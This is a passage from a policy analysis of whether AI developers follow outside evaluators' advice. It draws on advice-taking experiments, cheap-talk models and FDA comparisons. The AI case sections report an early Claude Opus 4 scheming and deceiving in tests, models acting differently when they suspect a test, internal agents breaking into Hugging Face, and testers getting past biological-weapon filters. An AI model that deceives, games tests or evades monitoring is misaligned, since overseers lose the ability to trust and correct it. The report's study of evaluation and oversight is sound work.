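The official approves the drug, and a researcher records a departure from the advice. For another drug, the official's initial estimate is 55 percent and the experts' is 30 percent. The official lowers the estimate to 45 percent and rejects the drug, so the researcher records agreement. The official gave the advice the same weight both times, but it changed only the second decision.

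The FDA's follow rate of 88 percent doesn't mean that the agency defers to experts more than students in experiments do, because the two measures count different cases. The follow rate includes cases where the agency and its advisers agreed from the start. The weight given to advice in experiments is calculated only when a participant's first estimate differs from the advice, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

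The share of an advised cut that fisheries ministers adopt is a closer equivalent to the weight on advice measured in laboratory experiments. Both divide the change the decision-maker made by the change the advice called for, but the fisheries measure uses last year's catch limit as an imperfect substitute for the decision-maker's first estimate.

### Confidence and power

*Some People Heed Advice Less than Others* (Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich, 2018) reports three studies with 793 participants. People who scored higher on agency, a personality dimension that includes assertiveness and ambition, gave less weight to advice, apparently because they thought they were more competent.

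See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, asked whether power has the same effect, which matters more for officials and executives. They ran four studies:

| Participants | Measure of power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 208 incoming business students, most still in full-time jobs | Their own ratings of their power at work | Colleagues rated the more powerful as taking slightly less advice (β = −0.12) |
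| 63 undergraduates | Their own ratings of their power over others | The more powerful gave advice less weight (β = −0.32) |
| 254 adults online | Researchers asked them to recall having or lacking power | Weight of 0.19 after recalling power, 0.28 after recalling its absence |
| 126 undergraduates | The same exercise | Weight of 0.19 after recalling power, 0.25 after recalling its absence |

β is the change in advice taking, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in power.

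In the online experiment, the advice was the correct answer rounded to the nearest dollar, although participants didn't know this. Those who had recalled having power were more confident in their first estimates than those who had recalled lacking it (4.3 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale), but no more accurate. In the last study, participants estimated university tuition fees. The powerful group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average and the other group's by $8,748, a difference that could be due to chance (p=0.086).

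These effects may not hold up, since other researchers have questioned whether recalling an episode of power reliably changes behaviour. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a failed replication of a related finding, that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. Galinsky, who helped develop the recall exercise, reported that its effects shrink or reverse when people have trouble thinking of an episode. The workplace survey avoids this problem, but its simple correlation between power and advice taking was only −0.09, which was not statistically significant. The relationship became significant after See and colleagues adjusted for gender, leadership ratings and how long the coworkers had worked together. Power probably makes people somewhat less open to advice, but the evidence for confidence is better.

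### From students to institutions

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, by Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, found two distinct literatures among 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020. Psychologists ran laboratory experiments, while management researchers observed advice in real organisations. The experiments better isolate the effect of advice, but the observational studies cover decisions with real consequences.

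A student loses nothing by accepting that a canal opened in 1869, but a company that accepts advice against its product may lose years of work. In most of the samples in the meta-analysis by Leon and colleagues, participants dealt with their advisers only through a computer, so they could not ask questions or argue. They also answered alone, whereas an agency has staff who check one another's work and may have to defend its decision in court. These differences could raise or lower the weight on advice, so 0.39 is not a reliable forecast for the FDA or an AI developer.

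Giving advice less than half the weight is not always a mistake. According to *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015), simple averaging is the right strategy when judge and adviser are equally competent, or when nobody knows which is better. FDA staff who have studied a drug for months may know more about its trials than a committee member, but less about how doctors will use it.

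Advisers in these experiments also have no stake in the answer. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that people discount advice in the laboratory because they are used to a world where trusting the wrong person can harm them. Their suspicion may be a habit that works well outside the laboratory. Economists have studied how much suspicion is justified when the adviser does have a stake.

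### A model of advice that costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an adviser who knows something the decision-maker doesn't. The adviser sends a message, and the decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both. Sending a message, true or false, has no direct effect on the adviser's payoff, and the decision-maker can't check whether it is true. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

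Suppose the unknown state, such as how strict a safety rule should be, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The decision-maker wants an action equal to the state, but the adviser wants one 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action and the one it wants, and both know about the adviser's bias.

The adviser can't credibly report the exact state. If the decision-maker believed every report, an adviser who saw a state of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the stricter rule. The decision-maker would learn to subtract 0.1, which would give the adviser a reason to report 0.7.

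A vague report can be credible. Suppose the state lies between 0 and 1, and the adviser says only "low" when it is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The decision-maker then chooses the midpoint of the range indicated, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high".

An adviser who sees 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65, so either message is equally good. An adviser who sees 0.29 wants 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15, so "low" is better, while at 0.31 "high" is better. The adviser has no reason to lie, because exaggerating would produce a much stricter rule than even the adviser wants.

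The same reasoning shows why two messages are the most that can be credible. For the adviser to be indifferent at a boundary, the range above it must be longer than the range below it by four times the bias, here 0.4. With two ranges, the first of length x, this gives

x + (x + 0.4) = 1, so x = 0.3

Three ranges would have lengths x, x + 0.4 and x + 0.8, which add up to at least 1.2 and so don't fit between 0 and 1. If the bias were 0.25 or more, even two ranges would not fit, and the adviser could communicate nothing.

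Two is the maximum number of messages, and fewer are possible. Lecture slides from Columbia University state the general result that stable outcomes exist for every number of messages up to the limit, including one in which the adviser's message carries no information and the decision-maker ignores it.

In the example, the decision-maker's average squared error is 0.083 without advice and 0.031 with the two messages, so vague advice removes about 63 percent of the error. An exact report that the decision-maker believed would remove all of it. The adviser would also be better off if exact reports were believable, with an average loss of 0.010 instead of 0.041. But promising to be honest wouldn't make them believable, because the decision-maker knows that the adviser would gain by breaking the promise.

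Advice is less informative when the adviser and the decision-maker have different interests, because a message is useful only if the adviser would have sent a different one had the facts been different. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an employer who asks applicants whether they are good workers. They will all say yes, so the employer learns nothing. If the adviser and the decision-maker want exactly the same thing, the adviser can simply tell the truth. If their interests only partly align, the decision-maker can believe the adviser about large differences in the facts but not small ones.

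An adviser has a reason to exaggerate when their preferences differ from the decision-maker's, even if the decision-maker's are the unusual ones. An adviser who cares only about public safety has a reason to exaggerate risks to a company that cares less about safety, and the company has a reason to discount the advice. Choosing an impartial expert therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Giving the decision-maker independent information can make the advice worse. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, studied a model in which the decision-maker also has some private evidence, and found that this could reduce how much the adviser revealed. One likely reason is that an adviser who expects the decision-maker to rely partly on other evidence can exaggerate with less risk of pushing the decision too far.

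### When the decision-maker can check

Cheap talk models are a poor fit for test results that others can reproduce. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, both from 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it.

In those models, silence can be revealing. Suppose companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can publish its score or say nothing. If buyers assume that a silent company scores 50, the average, every company above 50 will publish. The silent companies then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 will publish too. The same reasoning repeats until only a company with the lowest score has no reason to publish.

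The argument holds only if buyers know that each company has a score, publishing is cheap, and buyers treat silence as a bad sign. If some companies never ran the test, a company with a bad result can stay silent and look like one of them. A company that chooses which tests to run can also mislead buyers while publishing only true results. An outside evaluator with a fixed set of tests and a right to publish would solve both problems.

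Other people can check findings, but they can't always check the recommendations based on them. Another laboratory can repeat a test and find that a safeguard failed in 12 of 100 attempts. It can't confirm in the same way that 12 failures are too many, because that depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept. American courts made a similar distinction between findings and preferences in the air pollution rulings. A developer who distrusts an evaluator's motives will therefore find reproducible results more persuasive than an overall verdict.

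### Handing over the decision

The decision-maker in Sobel and Crawford's model always keeps the final choice. The economist Wouter Dessein asked in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) whether it would be better to give that choice to the adviser, who would use everything they knew but choose the option they preferred themselves.

If the decision-maker handed over the decision, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 would always choose an action 0.1 too high. The squared error would be 0.010, about a third of the 0.031 that the decision-maker gets by keeping control and hearing "low" or "high". In this example, handing over the decision is better whenever the bias is small enough for the adviser to give any useful advice. It remains better than deciding without advice until the bias reaches about 0.29.

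This result supports binding review, but it can also support leaving a decision with the reviewed party. A company usually knows more about its product than a regulator does. If the company's interests were close to the public's, the public might do better to let it decide than to rely on a regulator who knows only what the company chose to reveal. The case for delegation weakens as the company's interests diverge from the public's. It also weakens as test results become easier to check, since a regulator could then get the information without giving up control.

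### A release decision in numbers

The models so far concern whether the decision-maker believes the advice. A decision-maker can also believe it completely and still not follow it.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release an AI model. Release would bring a benefit of 20, all of which goes to the developer, and might cause harm of 1,000. If p is the probability of harm, release is worthwhile for society when

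20 − 1,000p > 0, so p < 2 percent

The developer would bear only a fifth of the harm, or 200, perhaps through lawsuits and lost customers. The rest would fall on other people. The developer gains from release when

20 − 200p > 0, so p < 10 percent

Before an outside review, the developer thinks the probability of harm is 1 percent. The evaluator reports 5 percent, and the developer accepts this figure.

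| Probability of harm | Expected value to society | Expected value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +10 | +18 |
| 5% | −30 | +10 |
| 12% | −100 | −4 |

The report should stop the release, but it doesn't, because the developer still expects to gain 10. The advice has no influence on the decision even though the developer gives it a weight of 1, the highest possible. Repeating the tests and explaining them better would not help, because the developer already believes the result and the failure lies in its incentives.

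The developer would no longer gain from releasing at 5 percent if it had to bear more than two-fifths of the harm, or if it stood to lose more than 10, through fines or damage to its reputation, for going against published advice. But a penalty that applies only after negative advice also gives the developer a reason to avoid the review or look for a more lenient evaluator.

The developer might still accept advice to fix the model. Suppose a safeguard costs 3 and reduces the probability of harm from 5 percent to 1 percent. The developer's expected share of the harm falls by 8, so it will pay for the safeguard. If the safeguard cost 9, the developer would refuse, even though adopting it would reduce society's expected losses by 40. A developer could therefore have a high follow rate by adopting most of an evaluator's cheap suggestions while rejecting the advice that matters most.

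A plain verdict can sometimes prevent a risky release that a precise number would not. Suppose that before the review the developer sees a 92 percent chance that the model is harmless, a 4 percent chance that the probability of harm is 5 percent, and a 4 percent chance that it is 20 percent, for an overall estimate of 1 percent. If the evaluator says only "do not release" in both dangerous cases, the developer's estimate rises to 12.5 percent, the average of 5 and 20, and it holds the model back. If the evaluator reports the number instead, the developer releases the model in the 5 percent case. The verdict has this advantage only if the developer can't find out the number itself, and a developer that can run its own tests probably can.

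### Whether costly advice is followed less

The release example leads to the testable prediction that decision-makers follow advice less often when it goes against their interests. Several of the records fit this prediction. Fisheries ministers exceeded the advice most for the countries facing the deepest cuts, and the World Heritage Committee usually departed from advice by giving a country the listing it wanted. Meta took down Hun Sen's video but would not suspend his account. The FDA has no product to sell, and one year after a vote it had departed about equally often from positive and negative advice.

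None of these records isolates the effect of the decision-maker's interest. Ministers may simply have ignored the advice, for example, and Meta had no choice about the video. Burdensome advice may also rest on weaker evidence. A fair test would compare easy and burdensome recommendations to the same decision-maker, backed by equally good evidence, with someone else estimating the burden in advance.

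Even that test would not separate disbelief from poor incentives unless the decision-maker also recorded its estimate of the risk before and after the review, as a judge does in laboratory experiments. If a developer's estimate stayed at 1 percent after the evaluator reported 5 percent, better evidence might change the developer's mind. If the estimate rose to 5 percent and the developer released the model anyway, the remedy would have to change what the developer stands to gain or lose. Developers may be reluctant to keep such a record, since proof that they released a model despite believing the risk was 5 percent would be damaging in a lawsuit.

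## What AI developers have done with outside evaluators' advice

No AI developer appears to have published estimates of a model's risk from both before and after an outside review. The public evidence is mostly short accounts of what an evaluator found and what the developer did next, many of them written by the developer. In these accounts, developers often fix specific flaws or improve their own tests when evaluators ask them to. Only one account contains explicit advice not to release a model. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether AI models deceive people, gave that advice to Anthropic in 2025.

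### Who assesses frontier models at the end of 2026

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute test models that developers share with them voluntarily, often before release. They study dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and look for ways around a model's safeguards. They give their findings to the developer and publish some of them. Neither can stop a release. The UK institute said in 2024 that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for companies' decisions to release the models it tested.

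Developers also invite private evaluators to test their models. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, its 2023 model. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception and the planning of laboratory work. Outside testers of OpenAI's o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates, according to survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025).

Until recently, many outside evaluators saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that this was too late, because a model can do serious damage while the developer is still using it internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo pointed out that this problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually tested.

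In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work as embedded evaluators (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees now have space in Anthropic's offices and can use many of the same tools as its risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

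Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. However, it said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it would have a strong commercial reason to keep the partnership.

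OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the organisations' work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
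| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control of them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the company's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception | Six weeks on site, with findings for the company and the public |
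| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask Apollo to leave out a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

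Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, was pleased with the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had not kept a promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements give each evaluator only the access that OpenAI thinks its task needs. They also focus on training and internal use, so the evaluators may never advise on whether OpenAI should release a particular model.

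Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the US government that they would use outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves".

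In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Some of the auditors may not be new, since OpenAI presented its four November agreements as a way to meet its commitment.

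None of these evaluators or auditors is known to have the power to delay or block a release. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release, but its members are directors of the company. In the European Union, the AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these powers. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

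Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on developers' decisions. Most of the evidence on how much influence they have comes from the older arrangements.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave Apollo an early version. Apollo put the model in situations where deceiving people would help it achieve a goal. The model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version to the public or use it internally. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

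Anthropic accepted that the early version had a serious problem. It said it had already noticed that this version was too willing to obey harmful instructions, a flaw it attributed partly to accidentally leaving some examples out of training. Many of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, so they were likely to expose this flaw. Anthropic worked on the problem and released a later version. Based on its own tests, Anthropic was confident that the final model behaved more like others already on the market, but the system card did not include a second assessment by Apollo.

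It is hard to say whether Anthropic followed the advice. It never released to the public the version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo objected to, but it released a later version without Apollo's approval. A researcher would record that Anthropic followed the advice if they counted versions, but not if they counted products. Counting versions is fairer to Anthropic, since Apollo had not advised against every future version. But then a developer could get a perfect follow rate by slightly changing each model an evaluator objected to before releasing it.

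When the FDA approves a drug on new data without a second committee vote, its staff still check the data. By contrast, Anthropic both made the fix to Claude Opus 4 and judged whether it had worked.

The advice may have had little influence on the release, because Anthropic said it was already working on the problem. The advice could still have led the company to test the final version more carefully. The effect of Apollo's advice against internal use is even harder to assess, because Anthropic's account was mostly about the model it sold.

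### Other cases that concerned the timing of a release

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it asked outside forecasters how the launch might affect competition between AI companies. According to the model's system card, they predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the pressure on rivals to move faster. The forecast was not a recommendation, although a company that wanted to avoid a race could easily have read it as one. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after finishing training. The system card does not state whether the forecast affected the release date.

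On July 11, 2025, Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and modify, because OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. The company released the models on August 5. Outside experts reviewed its tests before the release, so their comments may have contributed to the delay. But Altman did not attribute the delay to them, and the company may have had its own reasons to wait.

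An evaluator can also run out of time. In late January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no new examples of extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it would need long further experiments to learn much about how the model would behave outside tests, and it chose not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic explained this in its system card and released the model on February 5, less than two weeks after Apollo received the first version.

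This case would not count toward any follow rate, because Apollo gave no advice for Anthropic to follow or reject. It may still reveal more about a developer's priorities than many cases of agreement do, because Anthropic could have waited for the experiments and decided not to. An FDA official faced with an inconclusive trial can require another one before approving the drug.

No developer or evaluator appears to have reported a clear case in 2026 of a company releasing a model against an evaluator's explicit advice, or delaying one because of it. Evaluators may have given such advice privately.

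### The 22 recommendations on gpt-oss

Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and OpenAI cannot take it back. Before the release, the company therefore trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to test whether a malicious user could make it capable enough that OpenAI's own policy would require stronger protections. The company concluded that this was unlikely.

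METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported in the models' system card that it had acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It listed the recommendations it had and had not adopted, with reasons for its refusals. For example, it kept a biology test that a reviewer wanted it to drop, because it thought the test gave useful information that no other test provided.

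These figures give the clearest follow rates available for advice to an AI developer:

| Reviewers' priority | Recommendations | Adopted | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Lower urgency | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 22 | 11 | 50% |

If OpenAI had chosen 11 recommendations at random, a gap between the two groups at least this large would have appeared only about 3 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The company probably considered the reviewers' priorities, although the urgent recommendations might also have been easier to carry out. Some of the changes only clarified a paper's wording, while others required new experiments.

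The 50 percent rate is not directly comparable to the FDA's 88 percent, because the reviewers advised OpenAI on how to measure the risk, not on whether to release the models. A company could adopt every suggestion about its tests and still release a model whose results worried the reviewers. It could also reject half of the suggestions for good reasons and make a safe decision.

The outside review of gpt-oss is unusually well documented because both OpenAI and one of the reviewers, METR, published accounts of it. In October 2025, METR described its recommendations and how OpenAI followed up on them. By then gpt-oss had been public for 79 days, so METR's account could help outsiders check OpenAI's version of events but could not affect the release.

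### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since 2025, METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. The first report covered sabotage, the risk that a model might secretly work against the company or its users. For that review, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but found parts of the argument weaker than Anthropic did. METR published the review in October 2025, five months after the model's release.

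METR's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 also came after the release. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of the model's actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several steps in the argument needed more analysis or experiments. Its main worry was that the model might behave better when it suspected a test, which was close to Apollo's reason for not giving an assessment. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate this more deeply, along with whether the model hides its reasoning when it misbehaves.

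METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision, so METR's agreement in March does not show that it would have agreed to the release in February.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report 20 days after the date of the original. METR reviewed both, explained the differences, and expected the public report to change in the same way. In May, METR (2026) similarly published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of AI automating its research, and had access to five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version of that report.

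Publishing both reviews lets readers compare what Anthropic argued before METR's comments with what it argued afterwards, which almost no FDA decision allows. The comparison concerns how Anthropic described a risk, though, and a better description need not lead to a different decision about the model.

METR later questioned Anthropic's description of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August 2026 the company said publicly that the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the most likely figure just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

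In a separate assessment in November, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, wrote on December 4 that the company broadly agreed. METR may have persuaded Anthropic to drop the more cautious wording. But the November assessment used newer evidence, so Anthropic may instead have changed its description because its research had sped up.

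### Flaws in safeguards and monitoring

Developers seem most willing to act when an evaluator can demonstrate a specific flaw. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described what the American and British government institutes had found in their safeguards. Anthropic had given both institutes early versions of the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Testers found several ways past them, and one led the company to redesign part of the system instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic made some of these improvements before releasing a model with the filters.

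OpenAI said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on the biological safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. Some led to changes in the software or the training of the filters. The institute began this work in May 2025, before either product came out, but OpenAI did not give a date for each fix.

The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, which shows that it took the report seriously. Early access had helped the institute understand how the system worked, but it found the flaws after the product was already on sale, so the case is not an example of advice improving a product before release.

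METR reported gaps in the monitoring of internal AI agents at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

These responses are consistent with the earlier release example, in which the developer accepted only cheap safeguards, but they do not prove that cost was the reason. Reproducible flaws are also harder to dispute than general concerns, and developers had good commercial reasons to fix security problems that could harm their customers.

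### The cases together

The table includes cases where an evaluator gave only a finding, or declined to give one, because leaving them out would make explicit advice look more common than it is.

| Case | Evaluator | Finding or advice | Did it address release? | Developer's response | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Outside forecasters | Another six months' delay would ease competitive pressure | Yes, but only as a forecast | Released it in March 2023 | OpenAI |
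| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo | Do not release it or use it internally | Yes | Released a later version after working on the problem | Anthropic |
| Biological safeguards, 2025 | US and UK institutes | Several ways past the filters | No | Made repairs, some before release | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | US institute | Two security flaws | No | Fixed them within one business day | OpenAI |
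| gpt-oss, 2025 | METR, SecureBio and Kang | 22 recommendations on risk tests | No | Adopted 11 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, 2025 | METR | Catastrophe unlikely in the ways it examined | No | Released it | METR |
| Claude Opus 4 risk report, 2025 | METR | Risk very low, but parts of the argument weak | No, the model was already public | Published the report alongside METR's review | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Apollo | No formal assessment without longer experiments | No | Released it | Anthropic |
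| Claude Opus 4.6 risk report, 2026 | METR | Risk very low, but more tests needed | No, the model was already public | Revised the report | METR |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, 2026 | METR | "Roughly two" would be a clearer description | No | Broadly agreed with a later finding of about twice | METR and Anthropic |
| Monitoring of internal agents, 2026 | METR | Gaps in monitoring | No | OpenAI extended its monitoring | METR |

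Two of the 11 cases concerned release, and only Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 was an explicit recommendation. The developer was the main source for six cases. METR was a main source for the other five, so the public would know much less if it had not negotiated the right to publish.

The table contains only cases that somebody chose to disclose, so it is not a representative sample of outside reviews. It also leaves out routine assessments that ended without a known dispute. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in July 2026, and METR published summaries of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 that year.

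### Why there is no follow rate for release advice

There is only one explicit recommendation, so the follow rate is either 100 percent or zero, depending on whether a new version of Claude Opus 4 counts as the same model. If we count the recommendation as followed, the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 100 percent, so the record is consistent with a developer almost always ignoring such advice or always following it.

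Outside evaluators rarely recommend for or against releasing a model. METR's list of publications from October 2025 to November 2026 includes ten evaluations or reviews of particular developers' models and practices. Five review Anthropic's risk reports, two concern monitoring, two describe pre-release tests, and one covers the gpt-oss recommendations. None is listed as advice on whether to release a model.

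Some reviews are not connected to a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time. A finding from such a review might persuade a company to restrict its own use of a model, but there is no release decision for researchers to compare with the finding.

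Evaluators have reasons to avoid saying whether a model's risks are acceptable. That judgment depends on values as well as test results, and a government institute may not want to seem responsible for a product that later causes harm. A private evaluator also needs the developer's cooperation to test the next model. But when an evaluator only lists a model's dangerous abilities, the developer is free to decide what the evaluator would have advised.

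Researchers also cannot find out how much advice remains private. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on August 1, 2025, six days before the release of GPT-5. Sato, who works at METR, later wrote that the published evaluation, which OpenAI had reviewed before it came out, left out some context about this report. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, so there is no reason to think they concealed a warning. Still, an evaluator can give a developer its views shortly before a release without the public seeing the document.

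The amount that developers redact varies widely. For the frontier risk report, METR said that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that they rested partly on redacted evidence.

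A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about these redactions in November. White (2026) replied that the company could not provide the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Secret evidence would also limit what a follow rate could show, because researchers could tell whether a developer had followed a recommendation but not whether a refusal was justified.

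Since January 2026, California has required large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. Developers do not have to publish what the evaluators recommended or explain why they rejected any of it.

Selective disclosure could make developers look much better or much worse than they are. Suppose evaluators privately advised against 20 releases and developers followed the advice ten times. If the public learned about eight of the ten agreements and one of the ten refusals, the visible follow rate would be

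8 / (8 + 1) = 89 percent

If developers instead fixed problems quietly and evaluators mostly publicised disputes, the public might learn about one agreement and eight refusals. The visible rate would then be 1/9, or 11 percent, even though developers had behaved the same way in both cases.

Fixes made before publication also make follow rates hard to measure, even if everyone is honest. Suppose an evaluator tells a developer on Monday that a model is unsafe, the developer fixes it on Wednesday, and the evaluator's public report on Friday finds no serious problem. The advice worked, but the public record would show only that the evaluator had no objection and the developer went ahead, just as it would if the model had been safe from the start.

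An AI developer may send an evaluator several versions of a model within a few weeks, whereas an FDA drug advisory committee votes on a particular drug and a fixed set of trial results, neither of which the company can change quickly. To calculate how often AI developers follow evaluators' advice, researchers would need to know which version the evaluator tested, what it advised at the time, and how much the developer changed the model before release. They would also need this information for models that developers never released, because negative advice might have had the greatest effect in those cases.

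## How far the record carries over to AI release decisions

Nobody can say how often AI developers follow advice about releasing a model, so one argument that non-binding assessments may be enough relies on the FDA's record. No law obliges the agency to follow its committees, and it doesn't have to reply to them when it turns a drug down. One year after committees had voted against new drugs, the FDA had not approved 88 percent of them. If developers treated warnings the same way, they would hold back almost nine in ten of the models that evaluators advised against for at least a year. That would be long enough to fix many problems, and it would not require a new law. OpenAI also adopted nine of the 12 most urgent recommendations on gpt-oss without any legal duty to do so.

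The argument works only if the things that make the FDA listen to its advisers also apply to AI developers.

### What the FDA has that developers lack

The FDA does not sell the drugs it reviews. Companies' fees pay for much of the review, but a company owes the application fee whatever the agency decides. An AI developer, by contrast, earns revenue from a model it releases and may take customers from its rivals. The developer can fully believe a warning and still expect to gain by ignoring it, as in the earlier release example.

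The FDA can demand evidence from a company and refuse to approve its product. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) points out that the power to approve or refuse a drug before wide use also gives the agency control over how companies market it. An FDA committee therefore advises an agency that can stop the company, whereas an AI evaluator usually advises the company itself. How often the FDA follows its committees doesn't show how often drug companies would, because the companies don't have the choice. Meta can choose whether to follow its Oversight Board's recommendations, and published information showed that it had fully carried out 19 percent of them.

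FDA committees usually vote yes or no in public. AI evaluators mostly report findings, and the developer can often redact part of the evidence. If an evaluator never says whether a model is fit for release, nobody can accuse the developer of going against its advice.

Public scrutiny carries over better. The press covers AI closely, and a developer that released a model over an expert objection could expect questions from reporters and Congress, but only if the objection was public. Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 became public because Anthropic disclosed it. Publicity also doesn't ensure that advice is followed. European fisheries ministers have set catch limits above published advice for decades.

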